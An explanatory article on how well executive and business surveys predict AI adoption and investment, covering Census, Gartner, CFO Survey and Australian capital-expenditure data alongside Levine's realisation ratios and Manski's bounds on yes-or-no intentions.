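# How well executive surveys predict AI adoption and AI investment

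## What do executive surveys ask, and when has one predicted well?

An executive survey is a questionnaire that managers answer on behalf of their companies. Statistical offices, central banks, universities and commercial firms run these surveys, and many include questions about the future, such as whether the company will be using a certain technology by a certain date or how much it will spend next year. Economists, investors and journalists use the answers as forecasts. In the United States, the practice became established in the decade after the Second World War, when government and business wanted short-run predictions of investment and economists had no reliable way to make them. Survey organizations now ask the same kind of question about artificial intelligence.

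In February 2018 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2018) reported that 4% of chief information officers, the executives in charge of an organisation's computing, had implemented AI and that a further 46% planned to. The announcement gave no date for these plans, so the 46% cannot be checked against adoption in a particular year. Slides by a Gartner analyst, Elliot (2019), in *Key Trends in Applying Real-World AI*, show that 21% of the 3,138 respondents had chosen an answer about short-term planning and active experiments, and 25% one about medium- or long-term planning. The 4% and 46% together therefore do not show that half of these organisations would soon be using AI.

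Gartner still publishes figures for current and planned adoption side by side. Its *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents have deployed AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and that another 34% plan to within 12 months. These plans at least have a deadline, but the same page describes them as "effectively doubling" the rate of deployment, which assumes that the companies will carry them out.

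### Plans, guesses, expectations and moods

When the surveys were new, the economist Robert Levine distinguished "plans" from "anticipations" in *Capital Expenditures Forecasts by Individual Firms* (1960). At any moment, a company has some projects under contract, others in the approved budget, and vaguer ones that may not go ahead. A plan leaves out the vague projects, while an anticipation is the company's best guess at its total spending, with those projects included.

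Levine complained that the questionnaires of the time confused plans with forecasts. In their joint survey, the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission asked for "anticipated" expenditures, then explained that this meant costs "according to present planning". The publisher McGraw-Hill asked companies how much they "now plan to invest", and for some years presented the total as what industry expected to spend. By 1956 it was telling readers that the survey "isn't a forecast".

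The distinction changes what an analyst has to do with the answers. In Levine's equation for a single company,

actual investment = *k* × planned investment + investment planned later,

where *k* is above 1 if the planned projects grow and below 1 if they shrink. Anyone forecasting from plans must estimate both *k* and the later additions. Anyone forecasting from anticipations has only to correct for bias, since the respondent has already allowed for the additions. So a total of plans that comes in below actual spending may be a perfectly accurate report of what companies had decided at the time.

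Current publications on AI present four different things as intentions: a budgeted plan, a best guess, a yes-or-no expectation of use, and a general sentiment or ranking of priorities.

Budgets are the firmest of these, but they seldom list AI separately. In October 2025, Gartner (2026) asked more than 300 finance leaders about their 2026 budgets, and 75% said their technology budget would rise. Those budgets cover cybersecurity and ordinary software as well as AI.

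The CFO Survey, a quarterly survey of US financial executives by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, has asked respondents how much they expect their company to spend on AI in total over the next 12 months. *Internet Appendix to "Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce"* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the question, which does not require the company to have approved the spending. Respondents choose from brackets that run from $0 to over $5 million, and those in the top bracket then give a rough amount.

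Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks an even simpler yes-or-no question: "do you think this business will be using" AI during the next six months? Companies that already use AI and plan to continue answer yes. The share expecting to use AI therefore includes current users, and it can be compared directly with the share that reports using AI six months later.

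Other offices ask about plans to use or adopt AI, but it is less clear whether the answers include current users. In the summer of 2025, Statistics Canada found that 14.5% of Canadian businesses planned to use AI over the next 12 months. *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms*, by the agency's researchers Li and Liu, describes these businesses as "an additional 14.5%" on top of the 12.2% that already used AI, which implies expected use of 26.7%. If the 14.5% included current users, businesses expected a rise of only about two points. In the second quarter of 2026, 19.2% had used AI in the previous 12 months, according to Statistics Canada's *Business Conditions* (2026), which is well below 26.7% and well above 14.5%. Individual answers cannot show which reading is right, because Statistics Canada surveys different businesses each quarter.

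British figures carry the same risk of double counting. The Office for National Statistics' *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reported that 25% of businesses were using AI in late December 2025 and that 15% planned to adopt "some form of AI technology" within three months. An existing user about to buy a second tool could reasonably have given both answers, so the combined 40% is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

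Sentiment is the loosest of the four. In the CFO Survey, respondents rate their optimism about their own company and about the US economy from 0 to 100 (Graham, Meyer and colleagues, *Methodology*). Rankings belong here too. For its 2018 survey, Gartner (2017) stopped asking chief information officers about levels of investment and instead asked them to name the technologies that most set their organisation apart. A technology can rise in such a ranking while spending on it falls. No later figure for use or spending could show a ranking to be wrong, so rankings make poor forecasts even when people answer sincerely.

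### Who runs the surveys and who answers them

Statistical offices try to describe the whole population of businesses. The Census Bureau's BTOS has a sample of 1.2 million businesses, contacted in rotating groups. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economist Allen (2026) counts about 20,000 replies per round in late 2025. Nine in ten came from businesses with fewer than 50 employees. The person who fills in the form need not be an executive, and about one in ten answered "do not know" on AI. For investment, the Australian Bureau of Statistics (2021) surveys a random sample of roughly 10,000 businesses each quarter and asks them to reply on the same basis as their own management accounts. Each business reports its actual spending for the past quarter, along with a short-term and a longer-term expectation.

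Central banks and universities survey senior people instead. The CFO Survey's *About the Survey* lists chief financial officers, owner-operators, controllers and treasurers among its respondents. Recruiters buy lists of companies, call them in random order and ask first for a financial executive. The panel has about 2,500 members, of whom 602 answered a special set of AI questions in late 2025. The Atlanta Fed also runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which received 1,032 responses from executives to its AI questions in November 2025. The largest survey of this type is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. These respondents are more likely to know what their company has decided, but there are far fewer of them, and each panel must be weighted to represent an economy.

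Research firms such as Gartner mostly survey the managers who buy technology. Gartner's 2018 survey covered 3,160 chief information officers in 98 countries, whose organisations spent $277 billion a year on information technology. That is an average of about $88 million each, so the sample doesn't represent the typical small business.

Consultancies and vendors sell to the same market they poll. For example, Microsoft publishes an annual survey on AI at work jointly with LinkedIn, which it owns. A sponsor that recruits respondents through a paid internet panel may not be able to tell whether people who say they are executives really are. Separate evidence is needed to determine how much, if at all, sponsorship and sampling affect the figures.

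### What counts as adoption and as investment

A forecast can also look wrong when someone compares it with the wrong outcome. The four outcomes to distinguish are any use of AI, use at scale, spending on AI, and spending by the companies that build AI infrastructure.

The least demanding measure of adoption is any use of AI. In the BTOS, a company qualifies if it used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses did so between December 2025 and May 2026. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty gave 78% for November 2025. Most of that gap comes from weighting. The Census Bureau's rate is firm-weighted, so each business counts once regardless of size. The 78% is employment-weighted, so it estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI, and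 large employers are the heaviest users. The Atlanta Fed's list of technologies also includes robotics and autonomous vehicles. An executive's expectation about one of these rates is almost no help in predicting the other.

There is no agreed threshold for use at scale. Allen illustrates the gap between any use and heavier use with a survey of workers, in which about 41% used generative AI for their job in November 2025 but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Gartner's category "invested and deployed" is stricter than counting any use, but Gartner doesn't specify how much stricter. A company that says it plans to adopt AI can meet that plan with one team and a few licences.

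Questions about spending are also ambiguous, because companies do not book most AI spending as investment. The CFO Survey's broad definition includes chatbots, software, research, chips, data centres and even power production. When Baslandze and colleagues asked 183 of the executives how they would divide their AI spending for 2026, large companies put an average of 54% into subscriptions, services and training, 31% into developing their own systems and 13% into hardware. Small companies put 7% into hardware. The Australian Bureau of Statistics counts only the acquisition of new tangible assets as new capital expenditure, which leaves out subscriptions. An executive who reports a large planned rise in "AI investment" may therefore be describing spending that does not appear in capital expenditure statistics.

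The share of companies that spend anything on AI is a separate measure from the amount they spend. In the CFO Survey, 59% of companies had invested in AI in 2025 and 85% expected to in 2026. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 2025 figure comes from a yes-or-no question, while for 2026 the researchers counted every company that expected to spend more than zero, even if only on a $20 subscription.

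Companies that build AI infrastructure, chiefly the large cloud companies, need separate treatment because AI spending is much more concentrated in a few companies than AI use is. In the CFO Survey, the median company expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, but the mean was $8.3 million because a few respondents reported very large sums. A sample of ordinary companies can miss the few that contribute most to the total, or include one by chance. Customers' spending on AI and cloud companies' spending on data centres also need not rise and fall together. Cloud companies may build years before customers' subscriptions bring in revenue, or long after, so surveys of customers are at best indirect evidence of how many data centres will be built.

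### Four tests of a forecast

Suppose 10% of companies use AI in January. In a survey that month, 16% expect to be using it by July. In July, 12% are using it.

| Test | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the level | 16 − 12 | 4 percentage points too high |
| Share of the expected rise that happened | (12 − 10) ÷ (16 − 10) | one third |
| Direction | expected a rise; use rose | right |
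| Comparison with a no-change forecast | error of 4 points against 12 − 10 = 2 | the survey loses |

The survey's forecast had the right direction and was within four points of the actual figure. But only a third of the expected growth occurred, so a forecast of no change from January would have been closer.

Measuring the error in the level of AI use makes a forecast look better than it is when use is low or slow to change, because most of the level was already known on the day of the survey. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares expected use in the BTOS with actual use six months later. According to the summary in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the average error was within 2 percentage points, with wide differences between industries. In the year to September 2025, the share of US businesses using AI rose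 by 3.9 points in total, so an error of 2 points would be as large as half a year's growth. The trade publication TechInformed reports from the same paper that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%.

The share of the expected rise that happened is more revealing. A survey that predicts a rise beats the no-change forecast only if more than half of that rise takes place. In the invented example, the July figure would have to be above 13%, because it would then be closer to 16% than to 10%. The share exceeds 1 when adoption rises more than expected, and it is negative when use falls. It is unstable when the expected rise is small. The Census Bureau's recent figures for current and expected use are only about three points apart, so a sampling error of one point in the later figure would change the share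 by about a third.

Whether a survey correctly predicts the direction of change is a weak test of its accuracy when a technology is spreading, because a forecaster who always predicted an increase would nearly always be right. It is a stronger test for capital investment, which sometimes falls.

For spending, the level test is the realisation ratio, which is actual spending divided by the spending companies had said they expected. Levine, who called it the fulfilment ratio, pointed out that 0.95 and 1.05 are equally inaccurate but mean different things, because one company spent less than it expected and the other spent more. The no-change forecast can also be applied to spending, using last year's spending as the prediction. Levine cites earlier work in which the Commerce Department's survey was more accurate than this forecast.

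A survey that passes these tests on one outcome may still predict another poorly. Baslandze and colleagues defend their panel by showing that its forecasts of sales, prices, wages and unit costs lined up with what the same companies later reported for 2022 to 2025. Finance chiefs have forecast those quantities throughout their careers, but many had never drawn up an AI budget before.

Expectations and later outcomes must also be measured with the same question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. Reported use in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points between the old series and the new, to more than two and a half times its earlier level. Comparing an expectation from summer 2025 with an answer from the following winter would therefore show a large increase in manufacturers'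 adoption that was mostly due to the change in wording.

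## Do companies' investment plans predict investment in general?

Surveys of capital spending provide the longest record of forecasts that anyone can check against outcomes. By the mid-1950s, Levine had up to eight years of results from three of them. Two were American, one run by McGraw-Hill and the other by the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The third, run by Canada's Department of Trade and Commerce, covered public as well as private investment. It collected answers in December, before the forecast year began, while the American government survey collected them in March, when companies had already spent some of the money.

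### Accurate totals, inaccurate companies

In Levine's figures, a plus sign means that actual investment was higher than the forecast.

| Year | Actual US investment ($ billion) | Commerce–SEC error | McGraw-Hill error | Canadian error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 20.6 | +16% | – | −3% |
| 1948 | 22.1 | +3% | – | +4% |
| 1949 | 19.3 | −1% | −4% | +2% |
| 1950 | 20.6 | +15% | +10% | +5% |
| 1951 | 25.6 | −2% | +4% | +7% |
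| 1952 | 26.5 | +1% | +1% | +2% |
| 1953 | 28.4 | +5% | −2% | +4% |
| 1954 | 26.7 | −2% | −2% | −8% |

The Commerce–SEC forecast came within 5% of actual investment in six of eight years, and McGraw-Hill's did so in five of six. The Canadian forecast was usually too low.

These results are meaningful because investment changed substantially over the period, growing by 24% in 1951 alone. From 1948 to 1954, a forecast of no change from the previous year would have been wrong by an average of $2.2 billion. The Commerce–SEC forecast was wrong by an average of $1.0 billion, and was less accurate than the no-change forecast only in 1950.

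Both American surveys predicted that investment would fall in 1950, but it rose by 7%. Levine attributes the error to the Korean War, which began that June and radically changed companies' plans. He writes that the two surveys "missed no cyclical turning points", but this overstates their record, because they predicted the downturns of 1949 and 1954 but not the upturn in between.

Individual companies' forecasts were far less accurate. In both the Commerce–SEC and Canadian surveys, close to half of the companies missed their own forecast by 40% or more. McGraw-Hill's survey included more large companies, which tend to predict better, but just under half of the companies in its sample still missed by 30% or more.

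Investment plans predict national totals better than they predict individual companies' spending, partly because small companies' errors barely affect the total. A workshop that plans to buy one machine and buys two has missed by 100%, but it adds almost nothing to a national total that large companies dominate. Errors also offset each other in the total because some companies spend more than they forecast while others spend less.

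How well the errors cancel depends on whether companies make them independently. Suppose that *N* companies of equal size each have a typical percentage error of σ (the standard deviation), that the errors average zero, and that the correlation between any two companies' errors is ρ. The typical error in their total is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*).

If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the total for a thousand companies that typically miss by 50% is typically off by only 1.6%. Even a slight correlation of ρ = 0.05 raises that to 11.3%, and surveying ten thousand companies would reduce it only to 11.2%. A bigger sample therefore doesn't protect against a mistake that companies make together, as they did in 1950.

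Errors also fail to cancel out when a few companies do most of the spending. If one company accounts for a fifth of all planned investment and spends 50% more than it planned, it raises the total by 10%, and small companies cannot offset that. If nearly all companies leave the same kind of spending out of their plans, the planned total will be too low every year, however many companies reply.

### Were the errors random?

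Levine worried that the accurate totals of the early 1950s were partly luck. If careless or junior staff had filled in the forms, their errors might be random and would keep cancelling out. But if the errors had common causes that happened to balance out in those years, the surveys could fail badly when the economy next turned.

He tested this on 409 companies from McGraw-Hill's sample. The realisation ratio varied with the company's size, how fast its capacity was growing and how fast the national economy was growing. These three factors explained only about 6% of the variation between observations, but with 918 observations, the pattern was too regular to be chance.

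Levine also built an equation to predict 1954 investment more accurately than the companies' plans alone. Among 90 companies, plans alone accounted for 45% of the variation in actual investment, measured against each company's six-year average. The equation, which added company size and expected sales, accounted for 61%.

In a comment printed with Levine's paper, the economist Robert Eisner reported a similar result from a different year. He compared the 1950 investment plans that companies had given McGraw-Hill in 1949 with what the same companies spent. The plans explained 47% of the variation in spending relative to fixed assets, and adding recent changes in sales raised this to 61%. So although a company's plan often had a large percentage error, it helped to identify which companies would invest heavily.

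Neither result shows that such an adjustment would have improved a real forecast. Levine and Eisner fitted their equations to data from past years, and neither tested his equation on a later year. Levine presented his as an illustration of a method, and Eisner pointed out that a forecaster needs the coefficients before the spending takes place.

The more recent paper *Capital Budgeting Uncertainty and Misallocation* also follows the same companies over time, tracking the expectations, planned spending and later results of a nationally representative sample of Japanese companies. It finds that plans are a strong input into actual investment. It treats companies' freedom to change course when conditions change as a separate way of coping with uncertainty, so a company that departs from its plan has not necessarily planned badly.

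### American finance chiefs

*Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2015) compared companies' investment plans with national figures for business investment. The plans came from the CFO Survey, in the years when Duke University ran it without the Federal Reserve. Since 1998 the survey had asked by what percentage the company's capital spending would change over the next 12 months, compared with the previous 12. Planned growth, weighted by company revenue, moved closely with actual growth.

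The plans depended heavily on how executives expected earnings to change. When expected earnings growth was one percentage point higher, planned investment growth was about 0.6 points higher. Expected earnings explained the plans better than stock prices or measures of the cost of capital did.

But the earnings forecasts contained errors that anyone could have predicted from public information, such as companies' recent profits. Some evidence suggests that executives extrapolated, expecting strong growth to continue after a good period. Because many companies have good and bad years at the same time, they make errors of this kind together, and the errors will not cancel out in a total.

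A close correlation also does not show that companies spent the amounts they planned. If companies always spent 30% more than they planned, plans and spending would be perfectly correlated, but every forecast would be too low.

Baslandze and colleagues, who use the CFO Survey to study AI, rely partly on this work. They cite its published version as evidence that CFOs' forecasts of earnings and investment closely track what happens over the next 12 months, in good times and bad. Their summary is fair for investment but overstates how accurate the earnings forecasts are.

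Their own checks of the panel's sales, price, wage and cost forecasts do not cover capital spending. The checks also compare only yearly averages for 14 industries from 2022 to 2025. Averaging by industry hides the errors of individual companies, and those were the large errors in Levine's data.

Baslandze and colleagues also compared the panel's forecasts of sales growth with sales growth across the US economy. The forecasts were reasonably accurate from 2022 to 2025 but missed the strong recovery of 2021. As with the surveys of 1950, the large error came when conditions changed for many companies at once.

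### Seven estimates for one year in Australia

The Australian Bureau of Statistics publishes enough detail to show how a survey's errors shrink as a year approaches, and whether an analyst can correct them. The bureau produces seven estimates of total capital spending for each financial year (July to June). The first comes from the survey for the December quarter before the year starts. The first three estimates contain only companies' expectations, the next three combine actual spending with expectations for the remaining months, and the seventh is the final figure.

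Each estimate for 2025–26 was higher than the one before. The first comes from Metals Mine's repost of the bureau's release, *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, December 2024*, and the next two come from the site's reposts for March and June 2025. The later figures come from *Australian Private Capital Expenditure for 2025-26*, by the financial news service Newsquawk, and from its report on the seventh estimate. The realisation ratios in the last column are the final figure divided by each earlier one.

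| Estimate | Survey quarter | Expected or actual spending (A$ billion) | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2024 | 148.0 | 1.42 |
| 2 | March 2025 | 155.9 | 1.35 |
| 3 | June 2025 | 174.8 | 1.20 |
| 4 | September 2025 | 191.3 | 1.10 |
| 5 | December 2025 | 199.3 | 1.05 |
| 6 | March 2026 | 207.6 | 1.01 |
| 7 | June 2026 | 210.0 | 1 |

Companies therefore spent 42% more than they had first expected. The ratios for the fourth to sixth estimates are closer to 1, partly because a smaller share of each successive estimate is a forecast.

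Australian companies' early estimates of their capital spending are usually too low. *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey (2013)*, an article in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Bulletin*, reports that final spending on machinery and equipment outside mining was on average 30% to 40% above the early estimates. Small companies understated their spending more than large ones. The likely reasons include short planning horizons and a tendency to leave out routine replacement of old machines.

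The bias is sometimes in the opposite direction. CEIC's *Australia Private New Capital Expenditure*, a data provider's copy of the bureau's ratios, gives a first-estimate ratio for mining of 1.95 in 2005–06, early in the country's mining boom. Mining companies therefore spent almost twice as much as they had first expected. In 2012–13 the ratio was 0.84, so they spent 16% less than they had first expected.

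### Five ways to correct the bias

An analyst can correct an estimate by multiplying it by the ratio that seems likely to apply:

corrected forecast = companies' estimate × expected realisation ratio.

The difficulty lies in choosing the ratio. The Reserve Bank's economists compared five methods:

- the average ratio over all earlier years;
- the average over the previous five years;
- the previous year's ratio;
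- a regression that predicts the next ratio from the last one;
- the same regression with an added measure of business conditions from National Australia Bank's quarterly survey.

The economists tested each method by having it forecast later spending using only earlier ratios, starting with 11 years of history. They did this separately for mining and non-mining companies, and within each group for equipment and for buildings. The long-run average was the most accurate method in most cases, across most of the six estimates.

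Realisation ratios tend to rise when the economy improves, so it is surprising at first that knowing how business was going on the day of the survey did not improve the predictions. The economists suggest that the ratio responds to changes that become visible only after companies have answered, and that the more elaborate methods fitted chance patterns in past data. Levine's and Eisner's equations may have the same problem, since they fitted past years well but were never tested this way.

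The Australian Bureau of Statistics had already stopped publishing projections based on a five-year average of realisation ratios. In *The Application of Realisation Ratios to the Survey of New Capital Expenditure* (2009), it explained that such an average describes conditions about two and a half years earlier. When equipment spending began to fall in a downturn, the projections kept rising, and at an increasing rate. The very high ratios of the mining boom also stayed in the average after the boom years. The bureau found the method adequate when investment grew moderately but misleading when it changed fast. In place of the projections, it released the full history of ratios so that users could choose for themselves.

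A long-run average cannot foresee a turning point either. Its advantage is that a few unusual years have less influence on it.

For 2025–26 the arithmetic is simple. According to CEIC, the median ratio for the first estimate of total spending was 1.265 between 1988–89 and 2019–20. Using that median in place of the long-run average gives

A$148.0 billion × 1.265 = A$187.2 billion.

The uncorrected estimate was A$62.0 billion below the final figure of A$210.0 billion, and the corrected one was A$22.8 billion below it. The correction removed more than 60% of the error, but the forecast was still 11% too low. Companies had spent A$188.8 billion in 2024–25, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2025), so using that figure as the forecast would have been slightly more accurate. But nobody knew the 2024–25 total when the first estimate came out, so the comparison gives that forecast an unfair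 advantage.

Corrected forecasts remain uncertain even in ordinary years. The Reserve Bank published bands extending one typical error above and below each forecast. For equipment, actual spending fell within the band roughly 60% to 70% of the time. A few forecasts for buildings were very wrong. In 2005–06, for example, spending on mining buildings and structures was more than twice the corrected first estimate.

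### From the survey to national investment

Forecasters usually want to predict business investment as measured in the national accounts, the statistics used to calculate gross domestic product. The Australian survey covers only part of that investment. In 2013 it left out 4 of the 19 industries in the national accounts, and it does not count assets such as research and development. CME Group says the survey covers around 60% of business investment.

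The Reserve Bank's economists found that, for mining, corrected survey forecasts predicted investment growth in the national accounts better than the average growth of past years did. The survey covers mining more fully than other industries, and the mining boom had made past growth a poor guide. The forecast errors were still much larger for mining than for other industries.

Outside mining, the first three estimates were no more accurate than the historical average. The later estimates were more accurate, but they included actual spending for the year, so the economists did not consider the comparison fair. Their test also slightly favoured the first two estimates, because it assumed that forecasters already knew the previous year's full spending. A company's plans can therefore contain useful information even when the survey total, 12 months or more ahead, adds nothing to a forecast based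 on past growth.

### Data centres and the latest ratios

Companies outside mining have understated their equipment spending by more since the Reserve Bank's study. In CEIC's figures, the ratio of actual spending to the first estimate had a median of 1.51 from 1988–89 to 2023–24. It reached a record 1.90 in 2021–22, then fell to 1.81 and 1.75 in the next two years. These ratios use current prices, so unexpected inflation may have raised them. Mining's ratio for all assets was much lower in 2023–24, at 1.26.

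A long-run average does badly when the ratio stays high for several years. Multiplying the first estimate of non-mining equipment investment for 2023–24 by the long-run average of about 1.5 would have produced a forecast roughly 14% too low. Using the latest ratio available at the time, 1.90 for 2021–22, would have produced one about 9% too high. One year is not enough to overturn the 2013 comparison, but the case for the long-run average depends on the bias staying stable over time.

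Spending on data centres has since become large enough to noticeably affect Australia's national total. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Data centre investment continues to drive new capital expenditure* (2026), the current surge, which included large purchases of server racks and processing equipment, began in the September quarter of 2025. The high non-mining ratios of 2021–22 to 2023–24 came earlier, so data centres cannot fully explain companies' low first estimates. They probably contributed to the ratio of 1.42 for 2025–26, but the bureau's totals do not show by how much.

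Quarterly spending has also become erratic. Equipment investment in information media and telecommunications, the industry that includes data centres, rose by 199.6% in the March quarter of 2026 and fell by 53.0% in the June quarter, according to *New capital expenditure down 3.6 per cent in June* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2026). In the September quarter, total investment in that industry, including buildings, rose by 86.7% to a record. Capital spending by all industries rose by 12.2%, the largest increase since the mining boom in 2011. A few large deliveries can now determine whether a quarter's total rises or falls, and errors in companies' plans cancel out least under these conditions.

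The estimates for 2026–27 have also risen quickly. *New capital expenditure rises 0.4 per cent* put the first estimate 7.3% above the first for 2025–26, or at about A$159 billion. Multiplying that by the median ratio of 1.265 gives a forecast of about A$201 billion. Companies raised their expectations by 15.5% between the second and third estimates, which the bureau attributes to data centres and renewable energy. The fourth estimate, in *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, September 2026* (2026), was A$223.7 billion, 41% above the first, with three quarters of the year's spending still to come.

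## Why can honest answers still miss?

Many companies in the post-war surveys may have answered carefully and honestly and still missed their own investment forecasts, because what a company does next year depends partly on events that happen after it answers. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company will be using AI in six months, the economist Charles Manski worked out how large the resulting error can be. His paper *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989, published in a statistics journal in 1990) considers the best case, in which every respondent is honest and well informed.

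### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Manski assumes that respondents know the true probability that they will do something, given what they know on the day of the survey. They answer yes if it is above one half and no if it is below, so a yes can mean anything from just over a 50% chance to certainty. In his example, everyone has a 51% chance, so they all say yes and about half follow through, even though nobody made a mistake.

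The limits for a whole population follow from this rule. Let *p* be the share of companies that say yes, *a* the average probability of adoption among those companies, and *b* the average probability among those that say no. Then

later adoption = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Yes means at least an even chance, so *a* is between ½ and 1. No means at most an even chance, so *b* is between 0 and ½. Adoption is lowest when *a* = ½ and *b* = 0, which gives *p*/2. It is highest when *a* = 1 and *b* = ½, which gives *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or (1 + *p*)/2.

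Suppose that 20% of 1,000 companies say yes.

| Case | Adopters among the 200 that said yes | Adopters among the 800 that said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Answers taken literally | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| Highest | 200 | 400 | 60% |

The range of possible adoption rates is always 50 percentage points wide, but the survey's figure is rarely in the middle of it. If 20% say yes, actual adoption can be up to 10 points lower or 40 points higher. If 80% say yes, the range is 40% to 90%, so adoption can be up to 40 points lower but only 10 points higher.

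Questions about expected use count current users, which narrows the range a little. If 15 of the 20 points are companies that already use AI and are certain to continue, only the other 5 points are in doubt. The lower limit rises to 17.5%, but the upper limit stays at 60% because the survey doesn't measure how close the other 800 companies are to adopting AI.

These limits depend on four assumptions:

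- Respondents know their true chances. Executives who overrate their company's ability to finish projects do not.
- They switch from no to yes at exactly one half, which makes sense if a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad. Cautious executives who say yes only above 80% would widen the range in the example to between 16% and 84%.
- The sample represents the population.
- Companies' luck is largely independent. If a single event decides the matter for everyone, all of them may adopt, or none.

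Manski's respondents do not have to know everything about their company. A finance chief who hasn't heard about a trial in the engineering department can still give a well-judged answer if they allow for how often such trials happen.

### Do real answers stay within the limits?

Manski checked the limits against a study of Americans from the high school class of 1972. In autumn 1973 they said what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and a year later they reported what they had done. Of the men who expected to be working, 80% were, as were 42% of those who did not expect to be. Both figures are within the limits, which require at least 50% of the first group and at most 50% of the second to be working. But only about 16% of the people who expected to be taking a vocational course were doing so a year later, far below the 50% minimum for well-informed answers.

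In a 1970 survey of American women, 40.5% said they intended to have more children, and 34.0% had more in the next five years. By Manski's reasoning, this shortfall needs no explanation, although the demographers who ran the comparison looked for one. Even if the women's answers were well informed, the share who had more children could have been anywhere between about 20% and 70%. The women were much worse at predicting timing. Of those who intended to have their next child within two years, only 41% did.

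Errors in timing matter for AI because most adoption surveys ask about a fixed period, such as six or 12 months. An executive may correctly predict that the company will adopt AI but expect it too soon, and the answer will then count as an overestimate.

### Asking for a probability

Manski's remedy is to ask respondents how likely they are to do something. If the 200 companies that say yes have an average probability of 70%, and the 800 others have an average of 10%, the forecast is

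0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%.

The range of 10% to 60% shrinks to a single number, apart from chance variation. Even if respondents give only rough probabilities, by choosing from ten equal bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), the range is 10 points wide. A yes-or-no question is equivalent to offering only two bands.

The economist Thomas Juster had already tried this on households, as he describes in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966). In July 1964, US Census Bureau interviewers asked households whether they intended to buy a car. A few days later, they asked many of the same households to rate their chance of buying one on an 11-point scale, with each point labelled in words and numbers, such as "Very probable (8 in 10)". In January 1965, they checked which households had bought a car.

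The households made 67 purchases. Those that had said they definitely, probably or might buy within a year made only 37% of the purchases. Households with no intention of buying made 48%, because there were so many of them. Answers on the probability scale helped distinguish buyers from non-buyers within this group. The 180 households that gave a zero probability for the next six, 12 and 24 months made 8 purchases, while the other 120 made 24. Juster found that probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as intentions did. The advantage was less clear for household appliances.

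About 10% of the sample had said "don't know" when asked about their intentions, but all of them gave a probability on the scale. Among those unsure about buying a car in the next six months, 27% bought one, compared with 11% of households with no intention of buying. If the businesses that answer "do not know" to the Census Bureau's AI questions resemble Juster's households, an analyst who counts them as noes will underestimate adoption.

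Stated probabilities can still be biased. Households in Juster's survey put their chance of buying a car within six months at 12% on average, but 17% bought one, even though strikes had made new cars scarce.

The wording of the scale also matters. In an earlier test by other researchers, 97 households rated how definite their *plans* were, from "no plans at all" to certain. The answers bunched at the two ends and the middle, and were about as informative as a yes or no. Juster reasoned that a household without a plan would choose zero however likely it was to buy. A company with no AI plan could also choose zero, even if it was likely to adopt AI.

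Later work supports asking for probabilities. *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (2002) concludes that intentions questions would be more useful if they did, and Manski (2004) argues that economists should combine data on people's choices with the probabilities people report.

In the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives name five possible outcomes, from lowest to highest, for measures such as sales growth over the coming year, and assign a probability to each. This shows how uncertain they are and avoids a problem with single guesses. Suppose a company has a 70% chance of spending nothing on AI next year and a 30% chance of spending $1 million. Its most likely spending is zero, but its average spending, weighted by probability, is $300,000. If many companies are in this position and each reports the most likely figure, the total will be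 far too low. This may be one reason early estimates of investment are often too low.

### Plans and predictions can differ

Manski also separates predicting a later choice from making the choice now. Suppose a company is waiting for a security review of an AI tool. There is a 60% chance that the tool will pass and save $1 million, and a 40% chance that it will fail, in which case using it would cost $3 million. Asked whether it expects to be using the tool next year, the company should say yes, because the review will probably go well. Asked whether it would commit today, it should say no, because the expected result is

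0.6 × $1 million − 0.4 × $3 million = −$0.6 million.

For forecasting, Manski prefers the question about expectations because the analyst can interpret the answer without knowing how the respondent weighs gains and losses. Questions about "plans" mix the two, and Levine made a similar complaint about the post-war questionnaires.

### When do purchase intentions predict purchases?

Marketing researchers have compared intentions with purchases for decades, mostly among consumers. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000), in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services*, tested four intentions-based forecasting methods on data for four products, including cars and wireless services. All four methods predicted sales better than extending the past trend, and averaging their forecasts gave errors about one-third smaller than the trend's. An earlier study, however, had found that the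 trend did better. These products also had a sales history, which helps both kinds of forecast, whereas a company considering its first AI system has little experience to draw on.

*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997) examines why stated intentions predict purchases more accurately in some cases than in others. According to Morwitz's 2012 review of 60 years of research, *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior*, the factors include the type of product, how the question measures intentions, the respondent's experience and the time between the answer and the purchase. *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* reports that purchases of durable goods rise in a straight line with stated intentions, but that the relationship for branded packaged goods has a threshold. An analyst therefore cannot apply a conversion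 rate from one kind of product to another.

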